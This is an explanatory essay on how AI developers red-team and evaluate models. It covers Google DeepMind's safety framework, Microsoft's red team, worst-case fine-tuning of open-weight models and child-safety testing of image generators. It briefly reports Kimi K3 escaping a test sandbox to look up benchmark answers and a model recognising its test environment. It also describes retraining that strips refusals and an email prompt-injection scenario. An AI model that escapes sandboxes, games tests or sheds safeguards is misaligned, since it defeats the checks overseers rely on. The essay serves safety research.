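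A score can mislead even if nobody trains on the questions. Suppose the builders compare 20 versions of a model on the same 200 prompts, and every version has a true failure rate of 5%, or 10 failures on average. If the versions' results are independent, the best of the 20 will typically have only about 5 failures, by luck, so the builders will choose a version that seems to fail half as often as it really does. A separate group testing that version on fresh prompts would measure a failure rate of about 5%.

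When a test is kept secret from the builders, they cannot check whether a question was badly written or the grader made a mistake. Such mistakes are common in automated tests. When Google DeepMind's staff reviewed the answers that its automated development tests had flagged in recent Gemini models, the great majority were either false alarms or not serious. Builders who receive only a summary of a hidden test could spend weeks on a minor or nonexistent problem.

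Google is now trying a similar arrangement with outside testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares testing a model on questions it has already seen to giving a student an exam they saw in advance. Previously, either the outside tester had to trust Google with the prompts or Google had to hand over the model's parameters. The pilot runs a Gemini Flash Lite model on the test questions inside a protected computing environment. Google cannot read the questions, and the testers, who include Singapore's AI Safety Institute, cannot copy the model. These restrictions are a better guarantee than a contract, though so far they cover a small model rather than Google's strongest.

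A model can recognise a test even when the questions are hidden from its builders. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for an August release, reports that the model can correctly tell when it is in a testing environment, although it could not get around the restrictions there.

### What Google publishes about the results

Outsiders can learn little from a separate test team if the company does not publish the team's findings. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, after promising at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. A spokesperson said that Google had completed development and assurance evaluations before the release, but nobody outside the company could check this or see the results.

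Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), published in the same month as the model, describes much the same division of work, though it no longer uses the word "assurance". Automated and human evaluations run continuously during and after training. Specialist teams outside the model development team do the human red-teaming and give the builders only high-level findings. Automated red-teaming adds attacks that, unlike a fixed list of prompts, change in response to the model, and it can test far more cases than people can. The model then goes through ethics and safety reviews before release.

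The specialist teams also look for problems that Google's written policies do not cover. Other experts set child safety thresholds that a model must meet before launch. Gemini 3.7 Flash met them, but Google DeepMind does not publish the thresholds or the model's scores.

For the automated tests, the cards give only the change from an earlier model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the card for a September release, reports that safety policy violations in a multilingual test rose by 5.4 percentage points compared with 3.7 Flash. Google DeepMind calls this a slight regression. A rise from 40% to 45.4% would be slight, but a rise from 2% to 7.4% would mean that violations had more than tripled. The manual review is somewhat reassuring because it found the flagged answers mostly harmless or mild, but readers still need the underlying rates to judge how much the model got worse.

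### Alarms set below the danger level

Google DeepMind addresses severe risks in a separate policy, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Its main thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the minimum abilities that could allow a model to contribute to severe harm without added protections. They cover hacking, harmful manipulation, the automation of AI research, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

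Google DeepMind tests for these abilities with "early warning evaluations". It sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical level, so that staff have time to prepare before a later model reaches that level. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to significant but not severe harm. It has set two so far, one for CBRN weapons and one for a model that is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google DeepMind can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control.

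| Threshold | What it means | What Google DeepMind does | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert threshold | A model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment | Assesses how close the model is and prepares a response plan | Reached for CBRN weapons and hacking |
| Tracked Capability Level | The model could contribute to significant harm | Assesses the remaining risk before a general release | Not reached |
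| Critical Capability Level | The model could contribute to severe harm | Does the same, adds a safety case and recommends a level of security for the parameters | Not reached |

3.7 Flash came fairly close to the critical level for CBRN. Experts tried to use the model to work through two scenarios, and some of them obtained accurate and usable information for every step of both. Google DeepMind still placed the model below the critical level, because the average scores were modest and experts had to steer it explicitly to get certain details. The need for steering is quite a strong reason, since the level concerns people with low to medium resources, who would often lack the knowledge to do it. The average scores are a weaker reason, because an average can hide the few most successful sessions.

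It is also odd that the model set off the alarm for severe harm while Google DeepMind ruled out the lower, tracked level "with reasonable confidence". The two levels may depend on different scenarios, but the card does not explain this. In an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its estimates of harm from such weapons are highly uncertain because there is so little historical data. It therefore has to use judgement to decide where a level lies, as well as whether a model has reached it.

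An alert does not necessarily lead to new protections. If staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the response plan may be to move the alert threshold. That is reasonable when the first threshold was too cautious. But the staff who trigger alerts work for the same company as those who can move the threshold, so outsiders would need to see the old threshold, the new one and the reason for the change to judge the decision.

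### When Google DeepMind repeats the full assessment

The framework requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, staff first check after a post-training run whether the model has become meaningfully more capable. They use general benchmarks, facts such as the model's size, and sometimes a lighter version of the dangerous-capability tests. They repeat the full assessment only if the improvement could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

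Google DeepMind did not fully assess Gemini 3.8 Flash. It found no material improvement over 3.7 Flash in the relevant areas, and concluded from the older model's results that the new one was unlikely to reach any of the levels. This saved time when releases were coming quickly. Its *Model cards* page dates the card for 3.6 Flash to 21 July, 3.7 Flash to 13 August and 3.8 Flash to 2 September.

A series of small improvements could add up to a large one without ever triggering a full assessment. Under the framework, staff guard against this by comparing each new version with the last one that had a full assessment, rather than with the last release. If a later version followed 3.8 Flash, staff would have to compare it with 3.7 Flash. The remaining weakness is that the first check relies partly on general benchmarks, which might not show an improvement in a narrow dangerous skill. 3.7 Flash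 had already reached two alert thresholds, so there was less room for such a mistake than with a weaker model.

Gemini 4 Argon, the first model of a new generation, got a much longer report in October. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent outside testing for each kind of misuse, attempts to break the guardrails, a search for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the CBRN tests, and a broad assessment of loss of control. Google DeepMind found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although models were automating some parts of it with people still involved. In the same month, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. The two companies may differ, but they also measured different things.

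The framework gives a lot of discretion to the people who accept or reject the risk, whom it identifies only as "the appropriate governance function". For misuse, they have to approve protections before an external release, but not before internal use or further training. They can let a small release to trusted testers go ahead without the full assessment if they consider the remaining risk acceptable. If another company already offers a similar model with weaker protections, they may take that into account too. This is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one release, but if every developer reasoned this way, the least careful company would set the standard for the rest.

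### Microsoft's central team of attackers

Microsoft created its AI Red Team in 2018, and the team at first mostly attacked older kinds of machine learning. *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. About a quarter of the products were models. The rest were applications, plugins and Microsoft's Copilot assistants, so most of the team's work came after someone had chosen a model and built a product around it.

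This choice of products affects what the team can find. In one operation, it tested a video-processing application and found a serious security hole in an outdated video component, which a test of the language model alone would have missed. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that attackers look for the weakest part of a system, whether or not that part is AI. They recommend that AI red teams and traditional security teams combine their skills.

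The work therefore needs people with different specialities. Security staff look for security flaws in the software, and machine learning specialists attack the model. For subjects such as medicine or biological weapons, the team needs experts who can tell whether an answer is correct and dangerous. It also needs people who know other languages and cultures, because a reply that is harmless in one country may be offensive in another. In one operation, the team studied how a chatbot responded to users in distress, which requires some understanding of people as well as software.

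The team built PyRIT, a program that automates the repetitive parts of an attack, and Microsoft made it public in 2024. A tester gives PyRIT a goal and a set of starting prompts. PyRIT can rewrite the prompts, send them to the system and pass the replies to a grader. It can also base its next prompt on the replies, so one person can run thousands of conversations and then examine the most worrying ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this helps testers cover more risks, but argue that people still have to decide what to look for and judge the difficult cases.

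They also distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. Red-teaming results depend on the attackers' skill and time, so they are hard to compare. A red team that finds five problems in one product and ten in another may simply have worked harder on the second.

### The break-fix cycle for the Phi models

Microsoft used the red team during post-training of its Phi-3 series of small language models in 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues describe the process as a "break-fix" cycle in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024). The red team attacked a version of the model and reported the weaknesses it found. The builders then collected or wrote training examples to address them, retrained the model, measured it on safety benchmarks and returned it to the red team for another round.

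After several rounds, the model gave harmful replies much less often in the red team's tests. Like the rates from OpenAI's challenging prompts, these rates do not represent ordinary use, but comparing them across rounds is still informative if the attackers tried equally hard in each.

Microsoft's builders used the red team's findings to guide their choice of new training data, whereas Google's assurance group deliberately keeps its test material from the builders. Microsoft's approach probably fixes known weaknesses faster, but it makes later results from the same attackers harder to interpret, because the builders have been training against those attackers' methods. Microsoft's cycle of testing and retraining is good evidence that red-teaming can improve a model. However, a developer that wants to know how safe the finished model is should also test it with people or prompts that played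 no part in the cycle.

Microsoft's red team also tests models from OpenAI, whose products Microsoft sells and in which it has invested heavily. In 2025 the team spent several weeks attacking checkpoints of GPT-5's reasoning model before its release. More than 70 of Microsoft's security and safety experts took part. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, they covered 18 kinds of harm and used PyRIT to extend some of the tests to more than a million conversations.

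They judged the model safer than OpenAI's earlier o3 on dangerous capabilities and prohibited content. Long attacks tailored to the model still succeeded occasionally, but took a lot of effort. The experts were less satisfied with how it recognised and responded to some users in emotional distress. The team saw several checkpoints, so OpenAI could still have changed the model after an early finding. The team was more separate from the builders than Google's specialists were because it belonged to another company, although that company also stood to profit from the release.

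Microsoft also has a policy for severe risks in its own models, one of the twelve that METR compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Under the February 2025 version, Microsoft checks its most advanced models for early signs of dangerous abilities during pre-training, after pre-training, before deployment, and then at least every six months. A model that shows such signs gets a deeper assessment. The lighter early check serves much the same purpose as Google DeepMind's check for material improvements, but Microsoft's schedule requires it even when the model has not changed.

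### Working inside a red team

Company reports describe how red-teaming is meant to work. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) instead interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or are closely involved in it. Their average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of experience. Of the 15 whose employers the paper lists, six worked at technology companies and the rest worked for universities, independent testing firms or government projects.

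The study found that organisational resistance and inertia made red teams less effective, and that some red teamers were marginalised at work. Subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after launch, partly because the testing did not start from how such users behave. Ren and colleagues recommend user research and red-teaming throughout development, which would give a company more time to act on the findings.

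Earlier research that they review suggests why a company might not act on a finding. Managers under pressure to launch tend to give ethical concerns less priority. Reorganisations break up the relationships that staff would use to get a warning to the right person, and raising a concern may be personally risky. Companies can also adopt a safety policy without changing what their staff do. Publishing the findings would put pressure on a company to respond, but it has a reason not to publish results that could damage its reputation.

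The study is not direct evidence about Google or Microsoft, and its small group of mostly inexperienced testers in one country may not be typical. But it raises the question of whether keeping any test team separate helps. Testers can probably report bad news more freely when their managers are not responsible for the launch, but builders may find it easier to ignore people they rarely work with. Google's child safety thresholds partly address the risk of testers being ignored, because a model has to meet them before launch even if the builders disagree with the testers.

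The work can also be distressing. Red teamers may spend their days reading violent or sexual material and thinking about how to cause harm. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, note that this can harm their mental health and productivity. Sinha and colleagues compare the risk to the one content moderators face, and recommend limiting exposure and offering recovery services. Bullwinkel and colleagues want red teamers to be able to step away from the work when they need to. Automation can reduce how much of this material people have to read, but a person still has to judge the cases that programs cannot, and these may be among the worst.

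### Whether red-teaming a finished model comes too late

Majumdar and colleagues object that many AI companies test something they have already built. Red teams began in the military, where they challenged plans before anyone carried them out. Majumdar and colleagues want red teams to take part in seven stages, from the first idea for a product to its retirement. At the start, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI, who might misuse the product and what it must never do. Finding flaws in the finished model would be only a small part of the work.

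Developers cannot test most of a model's abilities before the model exists, so some red-teaming has to come late. The objection to late red-teaming is much stronger for products. Suppose a company plans an assistant that reads a customer's email and can send replies. A red team could point out at the design stage that a malicious email might contain instructions for the assistant, and the company could require the customer's approval before the assistant sends anything. That change would be much harder to make a week before launch. Sinha and colleagues add that many weaknesses in AI models have no known fix, which makes it more important to design the rest of the system to stay safe when the model fails.

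Microsoft's break-fix cycle and its work on several checkpoints of GPT-5 partly answer the criticism, because both gave builders a chance to retrain the model. Google's development evaluations give builders that chance even earlier. But a red team that helps design a product becomes less independent of it, since its members may be reluctant to report that their own advice failed. A company with several teams can avoid this by having one challenge the design and another, which has not seen the first team's work, attack the result.

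## Models released with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) loses control of its safeguards. Classifiers and system prompts are separate from the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. Refusal behavior is trained into the weights, but users can remove it with further training. Users also run their copies on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor for misuse.

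Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore needs to test the model as it will be released and also find out what it could do after a skilled person has modified it.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to answer this question for gpt-oss, two open-weight models OpenAI released in August 2025. They took a nearly finished checkpoint of the larger model and trained it further to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a model like it from scratch.

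To find out how much gpt-oss would add to what anyone could already download, OpenAI's researchers compared the retrained model with three open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They also compared it with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold for both kinds of risk.

Retraining easily reduced gpt-oss's refusal rate for unsafe requests to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. On one written test about creating biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Testing only the released version would have missed this ability.

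The other biology results were less alarming. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though some of the extra training was aimed at that skill. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, but some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

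Extra training in hacking made little difference to gpt-oss. The model scored below o3 on every hacking test, and no model could complete any of the simulated networks without hints. gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach too soon.

OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, on four more biology tests. The retrained model scored about the same as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing. These results were slightly less reassuring than those from OpenAI's own tests. METR also gave feedback on the work.

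It is hard to say how close this came to the worst case. The researchers had OpenAI's best training methods, which few attackers would have. But their training sets were fairly small and their harness was simple, so a patient group with better tools might have got further. They also didn't retrain the rival open models, so gpt-oss probably added less to the existing danger than the comparison suggests.

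OpenAI says the findings contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. A worst-case test mainly needs to happen early enough to stop a release, and this one did. However, the result was favourable, so the case does not show whether OpenAI would have kept the weights private after a bad one.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging a release only by how much it improves on existing open models. If ten developers in turn each raise the best open model's performance by a few points, together they could bring freely available models to a dangerous level.

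### Moonshot removes hacking material from training

Moonshot protected Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026, in a different way, by changing how it was trained. Moonshot had found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily during post-training. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot traced the increase to security-related material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

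Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its test, an agent receives a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the program run code the agent chooses. The scores in the table come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
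|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. An attacker could also make up for the loss by trying more often. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model's chance of success in one attempt would be:

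1 − (1 − 0.81)^(1/3) ≈ 43%

With five attempts instead of three, the released model would then solve about 94% of the tasks, more than the unfiltered version solved in three. This estimate probably understates the effect of the removal, because the released model may be unable to solve some tasks however often it tries.

The best argument for the removal is that it put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, which was already available. Otherwise, K3.1 Pro would have been the strongest open model in the table. This result fits the aim quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". But Moonshot designed and ran the test, and a difference of under five points on one test is weak evidence that the release met that aim.

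### Why the removal did not do more

Filtering had only a small effect here, although *Deep Ignorance* found that it could suppress dangerous knowledge quite durably. That study filtered the data from the start of training. K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, so it probably retained whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pre-training. Moonshot also wanted to keep the model's programming ability, which overlaps heavily with hacking.

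OpenAI had a similar experience when it cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training gpt-oss. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that cut. Researchers had removed both models' refusals before the tests. Removing some of the dangerous material seems to be much less effective than removing nearly all of it.

K3 may have been an accidental example of the same thing. The US science adviser Michael Kratsios has accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that such training could explain K3's weak hacking scores, since Anthropic's classifiers would have kept advanced hacking out of those outputs. If this conjecture is right, the missing material held down K3's hacking ability only until the next round of post-training.

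Moonshot's score of 81% is for the model as released, whereas OpenAI studied what gpt-oss could do if someone trained it further. The unfiltered version's 90.5% is a reasonable first guess at the score someone could reach by retraining Moonshot's released model on the security material that was filtered out, because both versions started from the same base model. Most individuals could not afford to retrain a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters, but a well-funded group could. Retraining the released model and testing it again would give a better estimate.

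### What the British test found

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports an external test of both models on three simulated company networks. AISI switched off the safeguards of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) gives the detailed results.

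The models started inside the first network, which had basic protections such as antivirus software. K3.1 Pro completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2. On a harder version, in which they started outside, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did. Each successful run by K3.1 Pro cost about $42. In 12 attempts, neither model got through the third network, which had no known weaknesses.

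There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. A model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. The networks also had no defenders to respond to alarms, and AISI did not test exploit writing, the skill that Moonshot's own test measured. Still, the results are good evidence that the released model is dangerous in absolute terms. In August 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete even OpenAI's easier simulated networks without hints.

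K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of AISI's tasks, so an attacker would not need to remove its guardrails for this kind of work. The choice of training data was therefore the main protection against hacking.

The result also complicates Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The general public never had Mythos 5, only the more heavily guarded Fable 5. So K3.1 Pro probably increased what an ordinary user could get a model to do, even if it did not exceed what the best closed models could do.

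### The interval before the weights came out

Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro on its own servers from 23 October and released the weights on 4 November. During those twelve days people could use the model, but Moonshot could still have changed or withdrawn it. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face.

There is little public evidence that anyone used the interval for safety testing. No outside test of K3.1 Pro seems to have been published before the weights were released, and AISI published its results almost five weeks after the release. To make the rollout of the earlier K3 reliable, Moonshot AI worked with open-source maintainers and the companies that would run the model, according to its paper *Kimi K3*. The interval for K3.1 Pro probably served much the same purpose.

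Outside testers assessed K3 before its weights were due. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July and promised the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. On average, K3 got to step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated network, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack.

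A week was enough for a useful preliminary test, although the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests the institutes could run. Moonshot went ahead and released the weights, which was defensible given how far behind K3 was, but the finding about safeguards also applied to its much more capable successor. An interval like this would protect better if the developer said in advance which results would delay the release and gave testers a copy of the model they could retrain.

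### Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek

Moonshot's comparison with and without the removal is unusual, and Maier suggests that people could ask other developers to publish the same comparison. Wallace and colleagues describe a weaker practice in earlier open-weight releases, where developers estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe prompts. They cite Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma reports from 2024. After the gpt-oss result, a high refusal rate should count as very weak evidence about an open-weight model. DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for R1 when Bowen and colleagues compared companies' reports in 2025.

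Some of the public evidence about Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models comes from rivals that used them for comparison. OpenAI found no clear difference between Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and the retrained gpt-oss on the written test about biological threats. OpenAI had bypassed Qwen's refusals but had not retrained the model. Moonshot's figure for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is another example.

These results are useful, but a company about to release its own open model benefits if existing open models look dangerous, because its release then seems to add less risk. Government testers have less reason to favour a particular result. In the July assessment, AISI and CAISI also tested GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and found it weaker than K3.

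### Anyone can test, and nobody can enforce a repair

One argument for open weights is that outsiders can test them without the developer's permission. Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, compared Moonshot's hosted K3, which had a filter, with the published weights running elsewhere without one. Few outsiders could make that comparison on a closed model. (The two versions also differed in whether the model reasoned before answering, so the filter may not explain the whole difference.) AISI lists other benefits, including private hosting and safety research. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations find flaws in their own software, especially old systems that rarely get a security review.

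The objection is that finding a problem does not fix the copies people already have. Constantin reports that K3 drew scrutiny in August for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Moonshot can train its next model to behave better and update the version it hosts, but it cannot make anyone else replace their copies. By contrast, Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 applied to every user at once. Governments face a similar limit. In October China proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws, but such rules can only affect later releases.

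Whether the benefit of wide testing outweighs the risk from unrepaired copies depends on the failure. If a model invents facts, wide testing helps users avoid the problem, and old copies do limited harm. If a model can help someone attack a hospital's network, one unrepaired copy is enough for an attack, and a public report of the weakness may draw attackers to the model.

Defenders can at least use tests of closed models to estimate how long they have before open-weight models gain the same abilities. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5. According to Faisal, AISI thinks open-weight models are likely to match the abilities of today's best closed models during 2027. Those closed models include GPT-6 Astra, which broke into the network that had no known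 weaknesses in every run it completed.

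## Image and video generators: tests for sexual and child-abuse imagery

AISI could measure how well Kimi K3.1 Pro hacks by letting it attack simulated networks. Testers of image and video generators usually can't ask a model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and count the results, because each success would create an illegal image. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) note in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing such images is a crime in most of the world. In Britain this includes images made with AI.

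The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that the law blocked developers from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, or made such testing legally risky. Developers therefore could not tell when a safeguard had failed or whether a fix had worked. The same was true for extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse imagery and gets it removed, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) puts the increase from the previous year at 26,385%, which implies about 13 videos in 2024. The IWF also found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

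### What testers can do within the law

Developers can start by checking the training data. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains the main method, perceptual hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint of each image and compares it with the fingerprints of known abuse images. The fingerprints match even if someone has resized or compressed the file. The IWF and the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) supply lists of known fingerprints, so developers don't need a collection of illegal images.

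In 2023 Stanford researchers searched LAION-5B, a public set of links to more than 5 billion images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open image generator. They found over 3,000 suspected child-abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000. Developers could have removed many of these by searching the set before training. However, hash matching finds only images that are already on a list. To find others, developers need a classifier, which makes mistakes.

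A generator trained on data without CSAM may still be able to produce it by combining things it learned separately, such as what children look like from family photographs and what sexual images look like from adult pornography. Testers can lawfully check for each ability by itself. A model that can't produce sexual images of adults probably lacks one of the abilities it would need. If it can, testers can check how well it combines harmless subjects that rarely appear together. This evidence is indirect, but a developer could reasonably treat a model that can do both as capable of producing CSAM.

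Testers can also test the filters around the generator separately. Let p be the share of forbidden requests that get past the filter on prompts, g the share of those for which the model makes an illegal image, and m the share of such images that the output filter misses. The share of forbidden requests that produce an illegal image for the user is then:

p × g × m

Testers can use written requests alone to estimate how many forbidden requests get past the prompt checks. To estimate how many abuse images the output filter misses, they need help from a body that may lawfully hold such images. They can't measure how often the model would produce an abuse image once a request gets through, but they can assume the worst and set that rate to 100%. If 2% of forbidden requests get through and the filter misses 5% of abuse images, at most 1 in 1,000 forbidden requests would succeed. The filter's miss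 rate is the weak point in this estimate, because cleverly worded requests may produce images that differ from those in the filter's test set, and nobody is allowed to generate them to find out.

### Britain's exception for authorised testers

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to create a legal defence for people they authorise to test directly whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or whether someone has adapted it for that purpose. The defence can cover all three kinds of image in the memorandum.

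Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, charge fees for it, and suspend or withdraw it. They can also make breaking the conditions a criminal offence punishable by a fine. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the IWF as possible testers, and the memorandum says ministers could also authorise someone inside a government department.

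The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but only some of it came into force on 29 June, according to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Before anyone can use the testing defence, ministers must also write regulations, get Parliament to approve them and then authorise particular testers. The factsheet, published in May, describes only a power to permit testing, and there is little public evidence that anyone has yet tested a model under it. Until that happens, developers in Britain still depend on the substitutes.

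The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that some campaigners wanted the government to go further. The defence permits testing but does not require it, so a careless developer can choose not to apply. It also can't protect a company's staff from prosecution in another country, and most leading developers are American.

### Thorn's commitments and the evidence that companies kept them

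In April 2024 the US charity Thorn and the non-profit All Tech Is Human announced "Safety by Design" commitments. Ten companies signed at the start, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Stability AI, but not xAI. They promised to keep abuse material out of their training data, to test whether their models could produce it, to release a model only after checking it for child safety, and to keep looking for misuse after release.

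Most of the evidence that companies follow such principles comes from the companies themselves. For example, Runway, which makes video generators, says in *Our Approach to Child Safety* that it uses hash matching, classifiers and language models to keep sexual content out of its training data, whether the content involves minors or adults. If this works, it removes the sexual half of the dangerous combination, although the models can still learn what children look like from ordinary pictures. Runway says it also tests each model before release "to the extent legally permissible". These are the right steps, but we can't tell from a description of them how often they fail.

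Outsiders have had little chance to find out how well these measures work. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, platforms have relied on fewer than a handful of opaque classifiers to find new abuse images, and the makers have been reluctant to publish evidence of how well they work. This was still true more than two years after the commitments. Thorn is not fully independent either, because it makes one of these classifiers, which OpenAI has used to check uploads. So there is some evidence that companies adopted the measures they promised, but very little about how much the measures achieved.

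### How OpenAI tests ChatGPT Images

OpenAI published system cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April 2026 and version 2.5 in September, and its *Deployment safety* page now lists one for version 2.6. According to the *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, OpenAI uses classifiers to reduce harmful material in the training data and builds on the safeguards of version 2.0. Those safeguards include the three kinds of filter that OpenAI described in April. The last column of the table shows how the legal limits above apply to each kind of filter.

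| Filter | What it checks | What most testers can lawfully use |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The user's words, before the model starts on an image | Written requests, both forbidden and harmless |
| Upload | Pictures the user supplies | Lawful pictures, which reveal false blocks but not missed abuse images |
| Result | The finished image, before the user sees it | The same |

OpenAI gave more detail about its red-teaming of an earlier generator, which it added to GPT-4o in March 2025. Staff first tested what the model could do without its safeguards, and used the results to decide where outsiders should look. Red-teamers from OpenAI's own network and from the company Scale AI then tried to get past the safeguards. OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of their conversations with the model into an automated test, which it could rerun whenever the safeguards changed.

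The test has two scores: the share of forbidden requests for which the system produces no forbidden image, and the share of acceptable requests it doesn't refuse. Suppose the set contains 1,000 requests of each kind. If the system produces forbidden images for 30 of the forbidden requests and refuses 50 of the acceptable ones, it scores 97% and 95%. Each extra filter blocks more acceptable requests. If three filters each wrongly stop 2% of harmless requests, independently, together they stop 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%.

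An automated test like this is good at detecting when a change reopens an old hole, but it is weaker evidence about new attacks.

The most informative public figures on filter accuracy are for a CSAM classifier that OpenAI released on 16 November 2026. NCMEC, which has the legal authority to do part of the testing, helped train and evaluate it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones.

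Suppose the old tool flagged 100 images, of which 25 were abusive. The new one would flag 52, including about the same 25. The share of correct flags would rise from 25% to 48%, and false alarms would fall from 75 to 27. This would greatly help the people who review the flags, as well as users whose innocent family photographs would otherwise be sent for review. But the comparison gives no information about abusive images that both tools missed.

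OpenAI released the classifier in stages. A few partners tried it first, and only organisations that OpenAI has vetted can use it now. The partners measured different things:

- Reviewers at fal, which runs image and video models for other businesses, confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown CSAM.
- At invideo AI, which makes video software, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
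- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

Only SafetyKit's figure measures missed cases, and it leaves out photographs and realistic images. OpenAI's own comparison covers images that people uploaded, so it does not give an error rate for the images ChatGPT Images produces. OpenAI (2026) published a model card with separate sections on tests with stored data, tests on real traffic, performance across demographic groups, and known limitations. Rodriguez and colleagues still consider the model card a real advance because it shows organisations how to use such a classifier effectively.

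### Grok and the undressing of real people

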